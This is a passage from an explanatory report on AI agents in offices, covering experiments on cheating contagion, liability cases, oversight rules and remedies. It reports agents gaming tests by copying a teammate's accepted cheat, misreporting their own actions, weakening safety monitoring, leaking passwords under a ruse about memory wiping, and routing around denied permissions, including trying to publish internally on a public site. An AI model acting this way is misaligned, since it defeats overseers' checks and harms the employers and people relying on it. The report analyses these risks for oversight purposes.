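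When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of each member's work, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not always stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but they stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated, because the rejected cheats still showed them how to pass the test. Warnings worked better when they came early. When a teammate posted a message naming the faulty test, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18. When the record already contained an accepted cheat, 82% still cheated after the warning.

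Cheating also carried over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Most of these figures are for one OpenAI model, and the pattern held for every OpenAI model in the study. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates for office work could be quite different.

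This could easily happen in an office, where an agent often looks at earlier records to see how to fill in a form. Suppose that last month's approved claims include a dinner that somebody split in two to stay under the meal limit. An agent may infer that splitting a claim is allowed and copy the method. Vaid's results suggest starting a new conversation for each batch of claims and removing such entries from the agent's view, because marking them as wrong leaves the method visible.

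Agents can also weaken the supervision. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Who answers for a mistake

An employer is usually responsible to people outside the company for what its AI agent does. Companies are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and software is not a legal person that can be held liable itself. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a claim by Jake Moffatt, a customer who had been told by Air Canada's chatbot that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy said otherwise, and it argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning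 applies easily to an agent that emails an unapproved offer. If the recipient had good reason to think the sender had authority, the company may have to honour the offer.

Inside the company, employees answer for breaking their own duties, for instance by using an agent against the rules or signing a declaration without reading it. Blaming an employee is much harder to justify if the employer supplied the agent and set the pace. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, use the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where someone is held responsible without having enough control. A clerk who must approve 200 requests a day and misses an error in one is in this position. Because the record shows that the clerk approved the request, the approval step may protect only the employer.

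Zhu and colleagues note that ignorance doesn't excuse an organisation that had an obligation to obtain the knowledge it lacked. The drug maker whose agent "never told" it about a required test is a clear case.

Professionals also keep their usual responsibilities. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a law firm whose agents review contracts while its lawyers remain accountable for the advice. Liu argues that a firm should specify in advance which agent outputs may enter such work, what evidence must come with them and where human judgement is mandatory. These requirements add to the work of checking, but the evidence gives lawyers something to check besides fluent text.

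The vendor is the hardest of the three to hold responsible. Its contract with the employer settles most disputes, and vendors commonly limit what they will pay. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models makes the companies that deploy them responsible for appropriate use. A vendor is more likely to be liable if its product is defective. New EU liability rules treat software as a product and cover products sold from 9 December 2026. They compensate individuals for injury, damaged property or lost data, so they won't help a company whose agent paid the wrong supplier.

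### What regulators ask of overseers

The EU AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight only for high-risk systems. In an office, these include systems that screen job applicants, evaluate staff or influence promotions and dismissals, but not an agent that fills in expense claims.

The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to over-trust it. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The amendments of July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems of this kind.

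Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. The experiments on approvals support this objection. An employer could train a recruiter, give them authority to overrule the agent and still find that they accept nearly every ranking. A better test of compliance would be how often the recruiter overrules the agent when it is wrong.

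In finance, FINRA's oversight report of December 2025 warns brokerage firms that an agent may act without a person's approval or beyond what the user intended, and that a long series of steps can be hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider where a person should intervene, how to track the agent's actions and how to restrict what it can do. The report is guidance and adds no new rules, but FINRA's existing supervision rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a firm still has to supervise its agents.

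### Proposed remedies and their problems

If each agent had its own account, an auditor could tell its entries from a person's. But a separate account doesn't keep the agent from using somebody else's name, as the letter to the member of Parliament shows. It doesn't settle who is in charge of the agent either. The one Google tested had its own account and, by one colleague's count, nine bosses. Employees who bring their own browser agents will also keep running them under their own logins unless the employer's version is at least as convenient.

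Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, because it can't send a message if its account has no right to send one. Fry's agent had broad permissions. When Fry posed as a stranger and told it that its memory was about to be wiped, it handed over its passwords and then posted them on a public website. Maginnis blamed the combination of access to private data, access to the internet and exposure to instructions from untrusted people. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the leak.

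The main objection is the upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sealed-off environments for agents as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring. Permissions also can't express everything the user meant. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, finds that an agent can respect every boundary and still do more than the task required, and that agents look for another route when somebody denies a request. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but an automated check stopped it. An employer therefore has to block the alternatives as well as the obvious route.

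An employer can use activity logs to reconstruct what an agent did. Logs also make sampling far more useful, because the reviewer can see the steps as well as the result. But logs can't retract a sent message, and few people will read several thousand lines unless something has already gone wrong. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, so the log should come from the email system or database that the agent acted on, not from the agent's summary.

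When an agent has a named owner, colleagues know whom to call, and someone is responsible for noticing when the agent's permissions are out of date. An owner who lacks the power to stop the agent or enough time to watch it can only take the blame for its mistakes. Someone who owns 50 agents is unlikely to have that time. An agent also keeps working when its owner goes on holiday or leaves the job, so it matters who takes over.

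Microsoft has proposed changing what the model aims for. Hennis explains that a model must fail a task if success would meaningfully violate the company's draft code of conduct. The model must also accept shutdown, stop at an agreed point unless someone renews its authority, and not hide its actions from auditors. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) describes this as a response to the concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to accomplish a task.

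For mandatory tasks this is the right order of priorities, because a late form is usually less harmful than a false one. The draft code has had little effect so far, because Microsoft doesn't yet train models on it and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also applies only to Microsoft's own models, not to the others it hosts, so an employer has to find out which model is behind each product. A written rule may not be enough either. The agents in Vaid's experiments were instructed not to cheat, but most did so once a teammate's cheating had succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 showed in the same experiments that a model can keep to such a rule under pressure.

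An agent that fails on purpose also leaves work for somebody else. If it abandons a tax filing at five o'clock on deadline day, a person has to finish it and may be too out of practice to do so quickly. Hennis advises telling whoever runs the service desk that a refusal may be intended behavior. The agent should also report why it stopped, early enough for somebody to act. Otherwise, an employee under pressure may hand the form to another agent that will complete it.
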